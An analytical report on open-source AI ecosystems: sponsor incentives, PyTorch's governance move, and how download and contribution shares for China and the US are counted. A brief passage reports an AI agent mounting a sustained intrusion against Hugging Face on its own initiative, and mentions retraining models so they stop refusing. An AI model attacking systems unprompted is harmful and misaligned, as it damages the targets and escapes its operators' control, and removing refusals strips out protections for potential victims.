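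Some downloads no longer involve a person's choice, because coding agents (AI programs that write and run code with little supervision) now fetch models from Hugging Face directly. Anthropic's Claude Code accounted for 67.8% of this agent traffic in April, 6.4% in May and 44.4% in July, swings too fast to reflect changes in people's skill.

### How people work together on code and on models

Contributions are better evidence of skill than downloads, so the sceptics also need to show that contributions to models differ from contributions to code. The sceptics' main support is Ye and Zhou's comparison. Ye and Zhou started from 437.6 million GitHub repositories, left out those created before 2016, the year Hugging Face started, and sampled about as many repositories as the models they could collect from Hugging Face. For each repository they counted commits, issues (discussions on Hugging Face)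 and stars (likes on Hugging Face).

Besides the gap in commits, they found that the average GitHub repository had 36 issues and 143 stars, while the average model had 0.2 discussions and 0.93 likes. These averages probably overstate the difference. The median GitHub repository had 16 stars and the median model had no likes, which suggests that the sampling favoured better-known software projects. The sampled models included many uploads that nobody had noticed.

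Ye and Zhou's data on the 10,000 most starred code repositories and the 10,000 most liked models allow a fairer comparison. The repositories had 23.6 million commits, about 2,360 each, while the models had 212,000, about 21 each. The gap is still more than a hundredfold among popular projects.

The researchers then linked any two people who had committed to the same popular repository. The average software developer had links to 422 others, and the average model developer had links to 7. They used an algorithm to find clusters of closely linked people. In the clusters of model developers, about half the members on average belonged to the same organisation. In clusters of people who took part in the same discussions, the figure was 9.2%.

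About 80% of the popular model repositories shared a committer with another one within a year, compared with 48% of the software repositories. Ye and Zhou conclude that the same small group develops most of the influential models, but the overlap could have other causes. Hugging Face's own staff make up almost a fifth of the committers on company models, and some of them may edit the pages of many companies. A company that uploads hundreds of models from a few accounts would also produce this pattern.

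Outsiders often discuss models, but they mostly share experience of using them. In discussions of models published by companies and other organisations, only 9% of participants belonged to the publisher. One user found that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave better results with plain text than with the special format for chat messages. Another connected a model to a company's spreadsheets to build a tool for sentiment analysis, which sorts text by the feelings it expresses. Both users needed some skill, but this work would not have taught them how to train a model.

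Ye and Zhou didn't count pull requests, which people hardly use on Hugging Face, or work done by email or in meetings. One interviewee described large companies supplying compute while smaller partners supply expertise and specialised data. Companies could share know-how in such deals without leaving a public record.

The comparison is strong evidence that working on published models teaches people little about making them. The sceptics would need further evidence to extend this conclusion to tools such as PyTorch and vLLM, because outsiders do write code for those projects that companies use to train and run models.

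### The reply that adapting a model is a capability

Defenders of contribution records reply that most countries and companies don't need to train a leading model. They need one that works for their purpose, and adapting a model takes skill too. Alibaba's Qwen team published only 54 of the 28,531 conversions of Qwen models into GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers. Conversion is fairly mechanical, but retraining requires good data and a way to check the results.

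Many useful applications are far from the frontier. Mozilla gives the example of farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis offline, from a model small enough to run on the phone. In New Zealand's far north, a broadcaster builds its own speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market.

Developers who could train their own models also adapt other people's. The AI Wire reports that most American open releases above 100 billion weights in 2026 were built on Chinese models, though the United States can plainly train its own. A country that mostly adapts models may therefore be able to train them but choose adaptation because it costs less.

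Those who adapt open models also start from better ones than they once did. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), on the Chinese news site ifeng, summarises Hugging Face's autumn 2026 review. In that review, leading open models matched closed ones on some tests after two to five months, and in some uses cost about a tenth as much. A business that can adapt such a model gets most of the economic benefit without knowing how to train one.

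Misuse doesn't require the ability to train a model from scratch either. A criminal who wants help with malicious code can run an existing model or retrain it so that it stops refusing. Defenders benefit from existing models too. Hugging Face's summer review describes an AI agent that carried out a sustained intrusion against the company on its own initiative. When staff tried to analyse the attack code with the leading closed models, safeguards blocked their requests, so they finished the work by running a compact version of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines.

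Developers can still struggle to use an open model well, though. In a developer survey that Mozilla ran with the research firm SlashData, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. Of 1,411 respondents, 27% named the cost of infrastructure or compute as an obstacle, the most common answer, and 18% named difficulty in fine-tuning. The share naming cost was between 25% and 29% in every region except Oceania, where only 39 people replied. That suggests developers meet similar obstacles almost everywhere, but the regional breakdown has no entry for Africa, and a survey of developers cannot show what a country with few developers lacks.

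The defenders argue convincingly that use matters, often more than the ability to train. But downloads are still not a good measure of use, because the totals mix a hospital that has carefully retrained a model with a website that fetches a search model every hour. Derivative models are closer to what the defenders have in mind, provided that researchers separate mechanical conversions from real retraining.

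### Restricting the inputs that are still scarce

If the sceptics are right, governments have more room to impose restrictions than Just Security's article suggests. Making the next model takes resources that are much harder to copy than a weights file, such as experienced teams, unpublished data and large numbers of chips. Controls on these could keep a country that only downloads models from learning to make them. Hugging Face, which favours openness, also says that having less compute than the large closed-model companies still limits what open developers can do.

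Such controls would do little to prevent misuse of existing models, because running or adapting a small one takes few scarce inputs. They also wouldn't keep out new models, because a country that can't train its own can download each new generation soon after release, as long as companies in China or elsewhere keep publishing weights.

Hugging Face cites research that developers' engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average, so people at the leading edge would soon notice the loss of those new releases. But many of the most downloaded models date from 2022, so much routine software would probably keep running for years on files companies already have.

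Inputs that are scarce in most countries are also less scarce in China, where companies train models a few months behind the best closed ones despite American controls on chips. Restrictions may still limit how many other countries can do the same.

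## The view that company sponsors decide what spreads

Most countries have no company that can train a leading model, so their developers work with models published elsewhere, usually by companies. Every Qwen derivative on Hugging Face began with weights that Alibaba paid to train and decided to release. Alibaba also chose the sizes, the licence and the release date. A developer in Jakarta can retrain Qwen for Indonesian, but only after Alibaba has published it.

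People who hold the sponsor view think the records mainly reflect decisions like these. They think a surge of downloads and derivatives in a country shows that a company found it worthwhile to give a model away, and that the surge may end when the company changes its mind. Much of the history fits this view. Habibi (2025) lists releases by large for-profit companies, including the transformer (the design behind most language models), the TensorFlow and PyTorch libraries, and Meta's Llama models.

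### Why a company pays for something it gives away

In 2002 the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole asked why anyone would write software and give it away. Part of their answer was that public code helps programmers' careers by letting employers see how good they are. Companies have their own reasons, and Osborne tabulates two decades of research on them in *Why Companies “Democratise” Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Four of these reasons matter most for AI.

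A company can profit from giving a product away if it sells something that people use with it. Suppose a company earns 10 million dollars a year by selling access to a model and 200 million by renting out servers. If publishing the model ended the income from access but raised server rentals by a tenth, the company would earn 10 million dollars more a year. The decision to publish is easiest for a company that earns little from its model, which helps to explain why trailing firms publish more than the leaders do.

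Free release also helps a company set standards. If most programmers learn its library or file format, other firms make their products compatible with it, as the company's own products already are. *The Private Value of Open Source Innovation* adds that wide adoption can give a firm more control over how a technology develops, and can surround the technology with related products that make customers reluctant to switch to a competitor.

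Recruiting is a third reason. One developer told Osborne that achievements in open projects make people easier to hire, and that this suits employers who want to be known as a good place to do such work. Recruiting may matter more in countries without famous AI companies. A developer at SCB 10X, the venture arm of a Thai bank, told another group of researchers that nobody will know how good a model is if the company keeps it in-house.

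Finally, a free model can hurt a rival that charges for a similar one. If customers can download a model nearly as good as a closed one, the closed model's owner has to lower the price or improve the model. A company that makes its money from advertising or chips loses little from this competition, but one that sells only its model could lose most of its income.

People inside a company do not always agree on what to share. Osborne studied 43 AI software projects that companies and other organisations donated between 2018 and 2022 to two foundations run by the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects. Of the 16 maintainers who answered his questionnaire, 38% said that developers had driven the decision from below. One maintainer donated his project, Ludwig, so that it would survive his leaving the company. Sixteen answers is a small sample, and Osborne discloses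 that he worked for the Linux Foundation as a research contractor. Even so, his results suggest that some of what spreads reflects what engineers wanted and managers allowed.

### Who writes the code in company projects

In *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-Hosted Open Source Software Projects*, Osborne, Ye and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the work sponsors do themselves. They analysed commits up to September 2022 in three widely used AI projects: Meta's PyTorch, Google's TensorFlow and Hugging Face's Transformers, a library for downloading and adapting models. They removed bots, merged duplicate accounts, worked out employers from email addresses, profiles and web searches, and left out anyone with fewer than five commits.

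In each project, the sponsor's staff wrote about 80% of the commits each year. Other companies wrote most of the rest, notably Nvidia, Intel and AMD in PyTorch. Transformers depended on the fewest people, with 7.5% of its contributors making 80% of the commits.

Some of the outside work on PyTorch was not independent of Meta. Quansight, the company that contributed most after Meta, was a consultancy that Meta paid to work on it. A Quansight developer said an observer would probably think the two groups were one team. Quansight would still appear in a commit log as an outside contributor.

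The ten developers whom Osborne and colleagues interviewed also described arrangements that leave no public trace. One worked for an AI chip maker and met privately with PyTorch's maintainers every two weeks to exchange release plans. His team's first goal was to make PyTorch run well on the company's chips. He found it hard to comment on other chip makers' proposals because they referred to information he was not allowed to see. The ten developers probably don't represent contributors as a whole, because all worked for companies other than the sponsors and they were the only people interviewed out of 350 invited.

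On the sponsor view, who can change a project's rules matters more than the 80%. Hugging Face once replaced the permissive licence on text-generation-inference, its program for running language models on servers, with a more restrictive one, without consulting outside contributors. One interviewee's start-up joined a handful of companies in forking the code under the old licence, which let them keep the code but split them from the shared project. The start-up also stopped contributing to Hugging Face's projects altogether.

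### What happened when Meta gave up control of PyTorch

In September 2022 Meta moved PyTorch to a new PyTorch Foundation under the Linux Foundation. *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (Meta, 2022) named representatives of AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia for the governing board. The move changed who could decide the project's future. The licence stayed the same, so anyone could still use and change PyTorch.

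*Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2025) used PyTorch's move away from Meta to test whether a sponsor's control deters other companies. A chip maker that spends a year adapting PyTorch to its chips can use little of that work elsewhere. If Meta then dropped support for those chips, the chip maker would lose its investment, so it may decide not to invest at all. Economists call this problem hold-up. App developers run less risk because they rely only on PyTorch's ordinary commands, which rarely change much. If hold-up was a real obstacle, chip makers should have responded to the move more than app developers or cloud companies.

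They collected every commit to PyTorch's repositories from April 2020 to September 2023, by 4,138 people, and assigned employers from email addresses and GitHub profiles, checking the most active contributors by hand. They treated April to September 2022 as a separate transition period, because Meta was then sounding out other companies in private. The method is difference-in-differences, as in Nagle's study of France, but here each observation is one person in one month:

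Y(i,t) = β₁ × Treated(i) × Post(t) + β₂ × Treated(i) × Transition(t) + person effect(i) + month effect(t) + error

Y is 1 if person i made a commit in month t and 0 otherwise. Treated is 1 for, say, employees of chip makers. The person effect accounts for some people always being more active than others, and the month effect accounts for changes that affected everyone. β₁ is the extra change in the treated group after the move, compared with the untreated group.

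Yue and Nagle's coefficients give the following chances that a contributor made at least one commit in a given month. The chances are low because the panel includes everyone who committed at any point in the three and a half years.

| Contributor's employer | Before (%) | Transition (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 12.1 | 15.8 | 12.4 |
| Chip makers | 9.9 | 18.0 | 20.2 |
| Other outside companies | 12.0 | 12.1 | 10.7 |
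| No known company | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

The chance roughly doubled for chip makers' staff. Yue and Nagle report a rise of only 47%, mostly because they divide by the later level instead of the earlier one. App developers and cloud companies showed a small decline that is not statistically significant. The increase after the transition for all outside companies combined isn't statistically significant either, so the result depends on the chip makers.

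Meta's staff became more active during the transition, then less active again. Several of its maintainers made their last commit just before the announcement. The drop is significant only if the analysis starts in May 2020 or later, because Meta's activity had been rising beforehand. Overall, the project gained few contributors, if any. Meta had less reason to invest in something it no longer controlled, and its reduced activity offset most of what the chip makers added.

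ChatGPT came out two months after PyTorch's move, but a general rush into AI software is unlikely to explain why chip makers contributed more to PyTorch. The researchers compared PyTorch with TensorFlow, which stayed under Google's control, and found that chip makers did not become more active in TensorFlow relative to other companies. Board seats do not explain the rise either, since Microsoft and Amazon had seats from the start and did not contribute more.

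Nvidia was the only chip maker whose contributions fell. Yue and Nagle suggest that the company had less to fear from Meta because its chips were so popular that PyTorch could hardly stop supporting them.

One limit of the study is that every PyTorch contributor experienced the move, so no comparison group was wholly unaffected. Nagle's research lab also receives money from the Linux Foundation, as the paper discloses. And Meta kept some control beyond its seat on the new board. In July 2024, its employees were still the only people who could merge changes into the main code, because Meta ran its own products from it.

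After the transition, outside companies seem to have followed PyTorch's sponsor, Meta, more than they replaced it. The researchers divided PyTorch's code into 158 parts and compared activity in the six months before and after the transition. Where Meta cut back, outside companies tended to cut back too. For every 100-commit change in Meta's activity in a part of the code, outside companies' activity changed by about 24 commits in the same direction.

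The study suggests that companies' interests largely determine who contributes, and that other companies can partly make up for a sponsor that pulls back. It also shows that Chinese companies openly wrote little of PyTorch's code. From April 2020 to September 2023, it attributed 31 commits to Tencent, 21 to Alibaba and 8 to ByteDance, against 52,851 to Meta. Some Chinese employees may have used personal email addresses, but these companies were using far more code than they contributed.

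In September 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai* (2026), Alibaba Cloud and the chip designer Cambricon joined the PyTorch Foundation at its highest level, with a seat each on the governing board and the technical council. Ant Group, a financial technology company, joined at a lower level. Huawei had been a member since 2023 and has worked to get its Ascend chips supported in PyTorch. Cambricon's and Huawei's membership fits the hold-up argument, since both need PyTorch to run well on chips that compete with Nvidia's. The foundation also says that more than 250 organisations in China contribute to its projects, but it doesn't say how much each contributes.

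### Who decides before a model is released

Sponsors control models more tightly than software, because most of the work on a model happens before anyone outside sees it. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia. The projects included Meta's Llama, Ai2's OLMo, and others for Polish, Thai, Norwegian and African languages.

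The researchers divided training into pre-training, which produces the base model from huge amounts of text, and post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and behave well. Outsiders rarely took part in either stage, although some projects pooled data, tests or training software. Post-training was especially closed. Hugging Face, for example, let a few start-ups try an unfinished version of its SmolLM model and used their comments. Open collaboration mostly began after release, when people adapted the finished weights.

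In company-led projects, company staff made the decisions, and the licence could extend the company's control past release. Meta's Llama licence requires derivatives to keep the Llama name, and companies above a certain size need a separate licence from Meta. Some developers also ask users to apply for access, which interviewees said discriminates against certain regions and organisations.

At least five of the 14 projects without a company in charge started from a company's model. SpeakLeash, a Polish non-profit with thousands of members, built its Bielik models on weights from the French company Mistral. Masakhane, a grassroots group working on African languages, adapted Llama. These projects decided what to add and for whom, but a company had already chosen the base model's size and initial training data.

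The largest volunteer effort shows how hard it is to do without a sponsor. The BigScience Workshop trained a multilingual model called BLOOM on a French public supercomputer, with more than 1,000 volunteers from over 250 organisations. Between 12 and 45 people worked on the project full time. Hugging Face coordinated it and was the only group to deal with the supercomputer's administrators, and its chief scientific officer had the final word. A participant from another group thought that deciding by committee had been slow and produced compromises.

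Some projects aren't controlled by companies. Ai2 and the state-linked AI Singapore are research institutes, and ten German organisations trained a model called Teuken together under a grant. Nearly all these projects have a sponsor, which may be a government, with access to compute. The sample is also selective, since the researchers looked for mature projects with open collaboration. One of the four authors works for Hugging Face, whose own projects were among the 14 studied.

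### Why the company share of downloads fell

The decline in companies' share of activity on Hugging Face seems to contradict the view that sponsors decide what spreads, or at least to suggest that their influence is shrinking. Hugging Face reported that this share fell from around 70% before 2022 to roughly 37% in 2025, while independent developers and those without a known employer went from 17% to 39% of downloads.

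Much of the change comes from independents, who in 2025 mostly compressed, adapted or redistributed companies' base models. Longpre and colleagues ranked publishers by downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. The top account, lmstudio-community, had 16.4%. It publishes converted copies of other developers' models for a program that runs them on personal computers. DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models were among the most popular that year, had 9.6%, and Alibaba's Qwen had 4.6%. When someone downloads a converted Qwen model from lmstudio-community, the company share falls even though Alibaba released the original.

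The rise of independent developers also began with a new base model. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40 to 60% of downloads. Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, then came out, and online communities and individual users began making their own versions in different artistic styles. Models of its type grew from under 1% of downloads to 20% within about a year.

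But repackaging does not fully explain the shift toward smaller developers. When Longpre and colleagues credit each download to the developer of the base model, the share going to developers outside the top 20 still rises, from 20% to more than half. Some of this rise may come from derivatives that do not name their parent model, but more small developers are probably also publishing models that people use. Sponsors therefore have less influence than the list of base models suggests. Repackagers have gained some influence because they decide which models come in a form that runs on an ordinary laptop, and Hugging Face says they now steer a meaningful part of what typical users can run.

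### What sponsors want in return

Alibaba has the clearest commercial reason to publish its models. Sharma (2026), writing for the legal and security site Lawfare in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, describes the free Qwen models as a way to draw customers to Alibaba Cloud, whose AI revenue helps justify about 17 billion dollars a year of new infrastructure. A company that adapts Qwen may well rent Alibaba's servers to run it. Hugging Face reports that Alibaba has also invested in chips for running open models in Chinese data centres.

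Moonshot has no large cloud business to bring customers to. It sells access to its own models, so a bigger company that hosted them could take its customers. When it published Kimi K3's weights in July 2026, the licence required large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. Sharma cites reports that Moonshot's income from paid access has tripled since then. A licence like this may allow a start-up to publish its only product, something one of the practitioners Ye and Zhou interviewed thought unlikely.

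DeepSeek's releases are more clearly connected to Chinese chips. In August 2025 it released a model in an unusual number format, which it said was designed for the next generation of domestic chips. When its newest model came out in spring 2026, eight Chinese chip makers had it running on the first day. Such coordination is a form of standard-setting, because a chip that runs a popular model well is easier to sell.

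Meta's gains are less direct. Linåker and colleagues quote its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that Llama will improve as more people use it. A Meta developer told them the company promotes Llama for other firms' products, such as phones, augmented-reality glasses and medical devices. Meta's income comes from advertising, so wide use of a free model costs it little and may make its rivals' paid models less profitable.

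Nvidia sells the chips that most models run on, so it gains whenever more people use AI, no matter who made the model. Hugging Face found that Nvidia had become the strongest contributor of new repositories among big technology companies. Nvidia also makes deals with governments that want their own AI systems. In the summer of 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations signed a letter warning the American government against broad restrictions on open models.

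Each company publishes for its own reasons, so it can stop. Companies have moved both toward and away from open release, with Baidu and OpenAI among those that became more open. Baidu, the Chinese search company, published nothing on Hugging Face in 2024 and more than 100 repositories in 2025. OpenAI had long opposed releasing its leading models' weights, then published two open-weight models in August 2025 under a permissive licence.

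Alibaba has moved the other way with its strongest model. It had published the weights of its Qwen3.8 models, including the largest. In November 2026 it launched Qwen4-Max without publishing the weights, as Bloomberg reported in "Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals". Its reasons are not public, but the decision makes economic sense, because a company gives up more revenue by giving away a model once it is good enough to sell against the leading American ones. Developers elsewhere can still use every Qwen model already published, but they have to buy access to the new one from Alibaba.

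### Free weights and a paid technology stack

So far the sponsors have been companies with separate interests. Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, argues that China's free models also serve a national strategy. She compares them with the telecom equipment that the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE sold to developing countries starting in the 2000s.

In 2006 ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in Chinese state credit to build a national network, without asking it to open up its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia came to depend on ZTE and had to split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some bargaining power. Sharma believes the same thing could happen with AI in a different form. ZTE's equipment was expensive and came with nearly free credit, whereas AI companies give away the weights and make money from what surrounds them.

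To use a model widely, a country needs chips, data centres, cloud services, software and trained staff. Chinese companies offer these along with the models. Huawei opened a cloud region in Egypt and launched an Arabic language model with it. It has also promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan. Zhipu, a state-backed AI company, markets AI systems to governments in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme.

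Sharma thinks the main danger is that a country will need the next model. The weights a ministry has downloaded will keep working, but they will fall behind newer ones, and the ministry will have to go back to the supplier for better weights. Each time, its adapted models, tools and engineers will become more closely tied to one family of models, making it harder to leave.

She is careful not to overstate how far this has gone. Moving a Chinese model to American chips takes only days. The main regional models in Southeast Asia deliberately draw on both American and Chinese base models. She calls a ministry that could retrain on an American model next quarter a shopper, not a committed customer. African projects already rely heavily on American clouds, and American companies run training programmes too.

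Sharma's own examples are also mixed evidence. In 2025 Malaysia announced a national AI system that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei's chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. This shows that Chinese companies sell models and chips as a bundle, but also that a government could still back out and that the United States had influence over the decision. The telecom comparison explains well how dependence might build up, but Sharma gives no figures for how many countries have become unable to switch.

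Nvidia, a US company, offers governments a similar bundle because it wants to sell chips, and Sharma concludes that the strategy follows incentives more than nationality. She extends the sponsor view by pointing out that the Chinese state supports several parts of the stack at once, so Chinese companies may keep publishing models even when a single firm's accounts would not justify it. Separately, China's government may also want control over releases, as it is reportedly considering export controls on the country's most advanced weights.

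### Limits on a sponsor's hold

The main reply to this view is that sponsors lose most of their control once they publish. A permissive licence such as Apache 2.0, which OpenAI used for its 2025 models, lets anyone change a model, redistribute it and sell services based on it. The publisher can license its next model differently, but it cannot take back rights it has already granted. When Hugging Face changed the licence terms of its server software, other companies carried on with the old version.

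The strength of this reply depends on the licence. The licences for Llama and Kimi K3 include conditions that mainly affect large companies, which are best placed to compete with the publisher, and have little effect on universities or small firms.

Independent derivatives also weaken a sponsor's control over what spreads. SCB 10X built the first version of its Thai model, Typhoon, on Mistral's weights and later versions on Llama, Qwen and Google's Gemma. AI Singapore used both Llama and Gemma for its Southeast Asian models, because Gemma handled the region's languages better and Llama worked with more tools. Teams that switch this easily do not depend on one company, and they can reuse their own data and tests with the next base model.

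Sponsors also have to keep publishing to stay popular. Hugging Face found that organisations lose share quickly when they stop updating their models. A company that closed its next model to earn more from it would probably lose many of the developers who had been improving and promoting the old one. Alibaba takes this risk with Qwen4-Max, but can reduce it by continuing to publish smaller models.

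Forking works less well for models than for software. The companies that forked Hugging Face's program could keep adding features because they had the code and programmers who understood it. Someone who forks Qwen3.8 can retrain it for new tasks but cannot build the next generation from it without a great deal of compute and data. Developers who lose a sponsor therefore need a new sponsor more than they need the right to fork.

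For now, teams that build on open models can choose among several companies in at least three countries, which have different reasons to publish their models. When one company closes a model, as Alibaba did, others can gain users by keeping theirs open. The Typhoon team could switch from Qwen to Gemma because Google was also releasing its weights for free. If the leading companies all decided at about the same time that their best models were worth more closed, a team like Typhoon's would have no leading open model to switch to.

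## How far the counts can be trusted

Published figures for China's share of open-source AI range from under 6% to more than 70%. They come from GitHub, Hugging Face and OpenRouter, a service that routes developers' requests to many companies' models. The table compares China's figures with the American ones.

| What the figure counts | Period | China (%) | United States (%) | China ÷ US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
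| New GitHub repositories, all software | 2024 | under 5.6 | 14.4 | under 0.4 |
| GitHub AI projects with ten stars or more | 2025 | 11.0 | 31.7 | 0.35 |
| Contributions to language-model tools | to August 2025 | 18.7 | 37.4 | 0.5 |
| Hugging Face downloads, one per user per day | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1 | 15.8 | 1.1 |
| Hugging Face downloads, the site's own figure | February 2025 to February 2026 | 41 | 36.5 | 1.1 |
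| Hugging Face downloads of models under a year old | 2025 | 44.2 | 27.9 | 1.6 |
| Downloads of some 1,500 leading language models | to March 2026 | 56 | 35 | 1.6 |
| New derivatives of those models | February 2026 | 70 | about 26 | 2.7 |
| Text that open models handled on OpenRouter | January 2026 | 72.7 | not given | |

The last column is a better guide than the shares, because the two shares in each row are fractions of the same total, while the totals differ greatly between rows. China's share of public code is at most half the American share, yet Chinese organisations' models get more downloads than American ones.

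### What each code count includes

The lowest figure comes from *Global Contributions and Collaborations in Open-Source Software* (2026), by the National Science Board, which oversees the main American agency for funding basic science. The report gives each new repository one unit of credit, divided equally among the people who committed to it in its first year. If two Americans and two Indians start a project, each country gets half a unit. A student's first exercise therefore counts as much as PyTorch, and a programmer who joined PyTorch in its second year earned no credit for it.

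The four largest shares for 2024 were 14.4% for the United States, 10.1% for India, 8.8% for Brazil and 5.6% for Germany, so China's was below 5.6%. The top seven countries together had over half, so the fifth, sixth and seventh had more than 11% between them. If China came fifth, its share was between 3.7% and 5.6%.

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, covers only AI projects with at least ten stars. These are 206,880 of GitHub's 5.58 million AI projects, or under 4%. India has 5.2% of them, half its share of new repositories, while China has 11.0%, about double its share or more. Chinese developers may concentrate more on AI, or their projects may attract more attention.

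*Open Source LLM Development Landscape 2.0* (2025), by Ant Open Source, a team at the Chinese company Ant Group, is narrower still. It covers just over 170 prominent projects for building and using language models, including PyTorch and vLLM, and the people who took part through issues or pull requests. American developers made 37.4% of the contributions, Chinese developers 18.7% and German developers 6.5%. In tools for AI agents, the American and Chinese shares were closer, at 24.6% and 21.5%.

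Part of the American lead in Ant's data comes from more work per person. Americans were about 24% of the developers with a known location and Chinese developers about 18%, and the average American contributed roughly one and a half times as much as the average Chinese developer.

China's share rises as the count narrows from all software to AI and then to language-model tools. This probably reflects a real concentration of Chinese effort on AI, although the three counts also use different methods to assign people to countries.

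### A 60% share that belongs to two countries

Ant's team also found that the United States and China together made over 60% of the contributions to AI infrastructure, the tools that train and run models. Chen and Jiang presented the same data in a talk for the Open Source Initiative, *Trends and Insights of China Open Source Ecosystem in AI Era*, but in the transcript the 60% is attributed to Chinese developers alone. Jiang's team at Ant Group helped produce the data.

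The transcript's claim that Chinese developers made over 60% of infrastructure contributions is implausible. American developers made 37.4% of all contributions but only 24.6% of those to agent tools, so their share must have been above 37.4% in infrastructure or data tools. It was probably infrastructure, because Ant Open Source describes data tools as the more widely spread field. If Americans made over 37% of the infrastructure contributions and Chinese developers over 60%, the rest of the world would have made less than 3%. A speaker or the transcriber probably dropped the words "the US and".

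Ant's data put Chinese programmers behind Americans in building the world's AI infrastructure, but a reader who relied on the transcript would conclude that Chinese programmers build most of it.

### Why the download shares range from 17% to 56%

Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal logs to count one download per user per day. They dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. They also ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because old software keeps fetching models that nobody is really using. For example, vLLM's automatic tests download a small model called OPT-125M that few people run for any other purpose.

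By this method, China had 17.1% of downloads between August 2024 and August 2025 and the United States 15.8%. Since June 2020, China had 6.3% and the United States 27.5%, so the Chinese lead is recent.

Most downloads in this count are not assigned to a country. Individuals' models drew 33.8% of downloads, and the researchers did not assign individuals a country, to protect their privacy. Models from international and online groups drew another 23.8%. Only the remaining 42.4% went to models from organisations with a home country. China's 17.1% of all downloads is 40% of that remainder, and America's 15.8% is 37%.

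Those are almost exactly the shares that Hugging Face published in March 2026, putting China at 41% for the past year. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* dates that year from February 2025 to February 2026 and gives the United States 36.5%, which leaves 22.5% for everybody else. Individuals alone had more than that in Longpre and colleagues' count, so Hugging Face must have left most of them out or credited their models to someone else. The periods differ by six months, and the close match could be partly luck. Even so, plotting 17.1% for 2025 and 41% for 2026 on one line would show a surge that probably didn't happen.

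The 44.2% appears in The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*, which reproduces a table from the same research project as the 17.1%. The table covers downloads during 2025 of models in their first year. It lists 2.7 billion for China, which implies about 6.1 billion in all. Longpre and colleagues counted only 2.2 billion over more than five years, after removing repeats, so the table must include repeated downloads. They also warn that their public dashboard relies on less precise data than their paper. Individuals have 13.9% of downloads in the table, against 33.8% in the paper. Programs that repeatedly fetch a company's model would produce that difference, as would a rule that credits downloads of an individual's modified version to the company behind the original.

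*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives China its highest download share, with Chinese models receiving 1.15 billion of the 2.04 billion downloads counted from November 2023 to March 2026. American models received 723 million and European ones 163 million. Lambert and Brand count only language models that leading developers have released since ChatGPT. This leaves out the image generators that individuals adapt and the older search models from American companies, two large parts of Hugging Face's traffic where China is weak.

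Their method also changes partway through. Up to July 2025 they removed unusual spikes from the daily figures, and from August 2025 they added unfiltered monthly totals. China's lead was 23 million downloads at the changeover and 428 million in March 2026, so nearly all of it built up in the unfiltered period. Some of that lead could consist of spikes that the earlier filter would have removed. Elsewhere in their report they put the total for the same models at over 3 billion, without reconciling the two figures.

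Alibaba's claim of 3 billion downloads in six months is the hardest figure to interpret. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) compares it with Hugging Face's 2026 counts of 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. But Alibaba supplied its figure in an emailed statement, and the total may include downloads from ModelScope and other sites. Lambert and Brand counted 153.6 million downloads of Qwen language models in February 2026, which would come to about 920 million over six months at the same rate. Faster growth, other kinds of model and other sites could account for the rest of the 3 billion. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Alibaba's models are seven times as popular as Google's.

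### Derivatives and tokens

The 70% share of new derivatives is easy to misread because it shows whose models people build on, not where those people live. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025) reported that Chinese derivatives made up 63% of those published on Hugging Face in September 2025, but its chart, which uses data from Lambert's project, sorts derivatives by the region of the base model. A Brazilian hospital that retrains Qwen would therefore add to China's share.

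Lambert and Brand count a derivative only if its page names a parent from their list and it has more than five downloads. They also leave out copies that someone has only converted to run on a personal computer. These rules make their count a better sign of real adaptation than Alibaba's total of more than 300,000. Their count still includes some junk, and they attribute a spike in June 2024 mostly to spam.

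In February 2026, 69% of new derivatives came from Qwen models alone. China's 70% is therefore almost entirely one company's share.

The token figures count the chunks of text, often parts of words, that each model handles on OpenRouter. OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand data on only the ten most used open models each month. Meta's Llama models went from 37.4% of tokens in January 2025 to zero by August in this data, but they may only have dropped out of the top ten. The 72.7% is also a share of open-model use, so it leaves out closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

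Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter because they thought that its selection of models and its user base were too limited, and that it overstates the use of models that customers can't easily reach elsewhere. A single model can also swing the monthly figures. Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, released a model in December 2025 that had 27.2% of the tokens by January.

The token data provide a useful check because they don't depend on downloads. Qwen led in downloads, while DeepSeek and Xiaomi led in tokens, but by both measures Chinese open models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025.

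### Developers in the wrong country, or in none

Researchers place developers by the location in their GitHub profiles or by IP address, which shows where a connection enters the internet. Both methods produce errors for China.

Earlier editions of the AI Index located Chinese and Hong Kong projects by IP address. Many people there use VPNs, so a programmer in Shanghai could appear to be in Los Angeles. Stanford HAI found that this systematically misplaced projects. It now uses profile locations for China and Hong Kong but still uses IP addresses for every other country.

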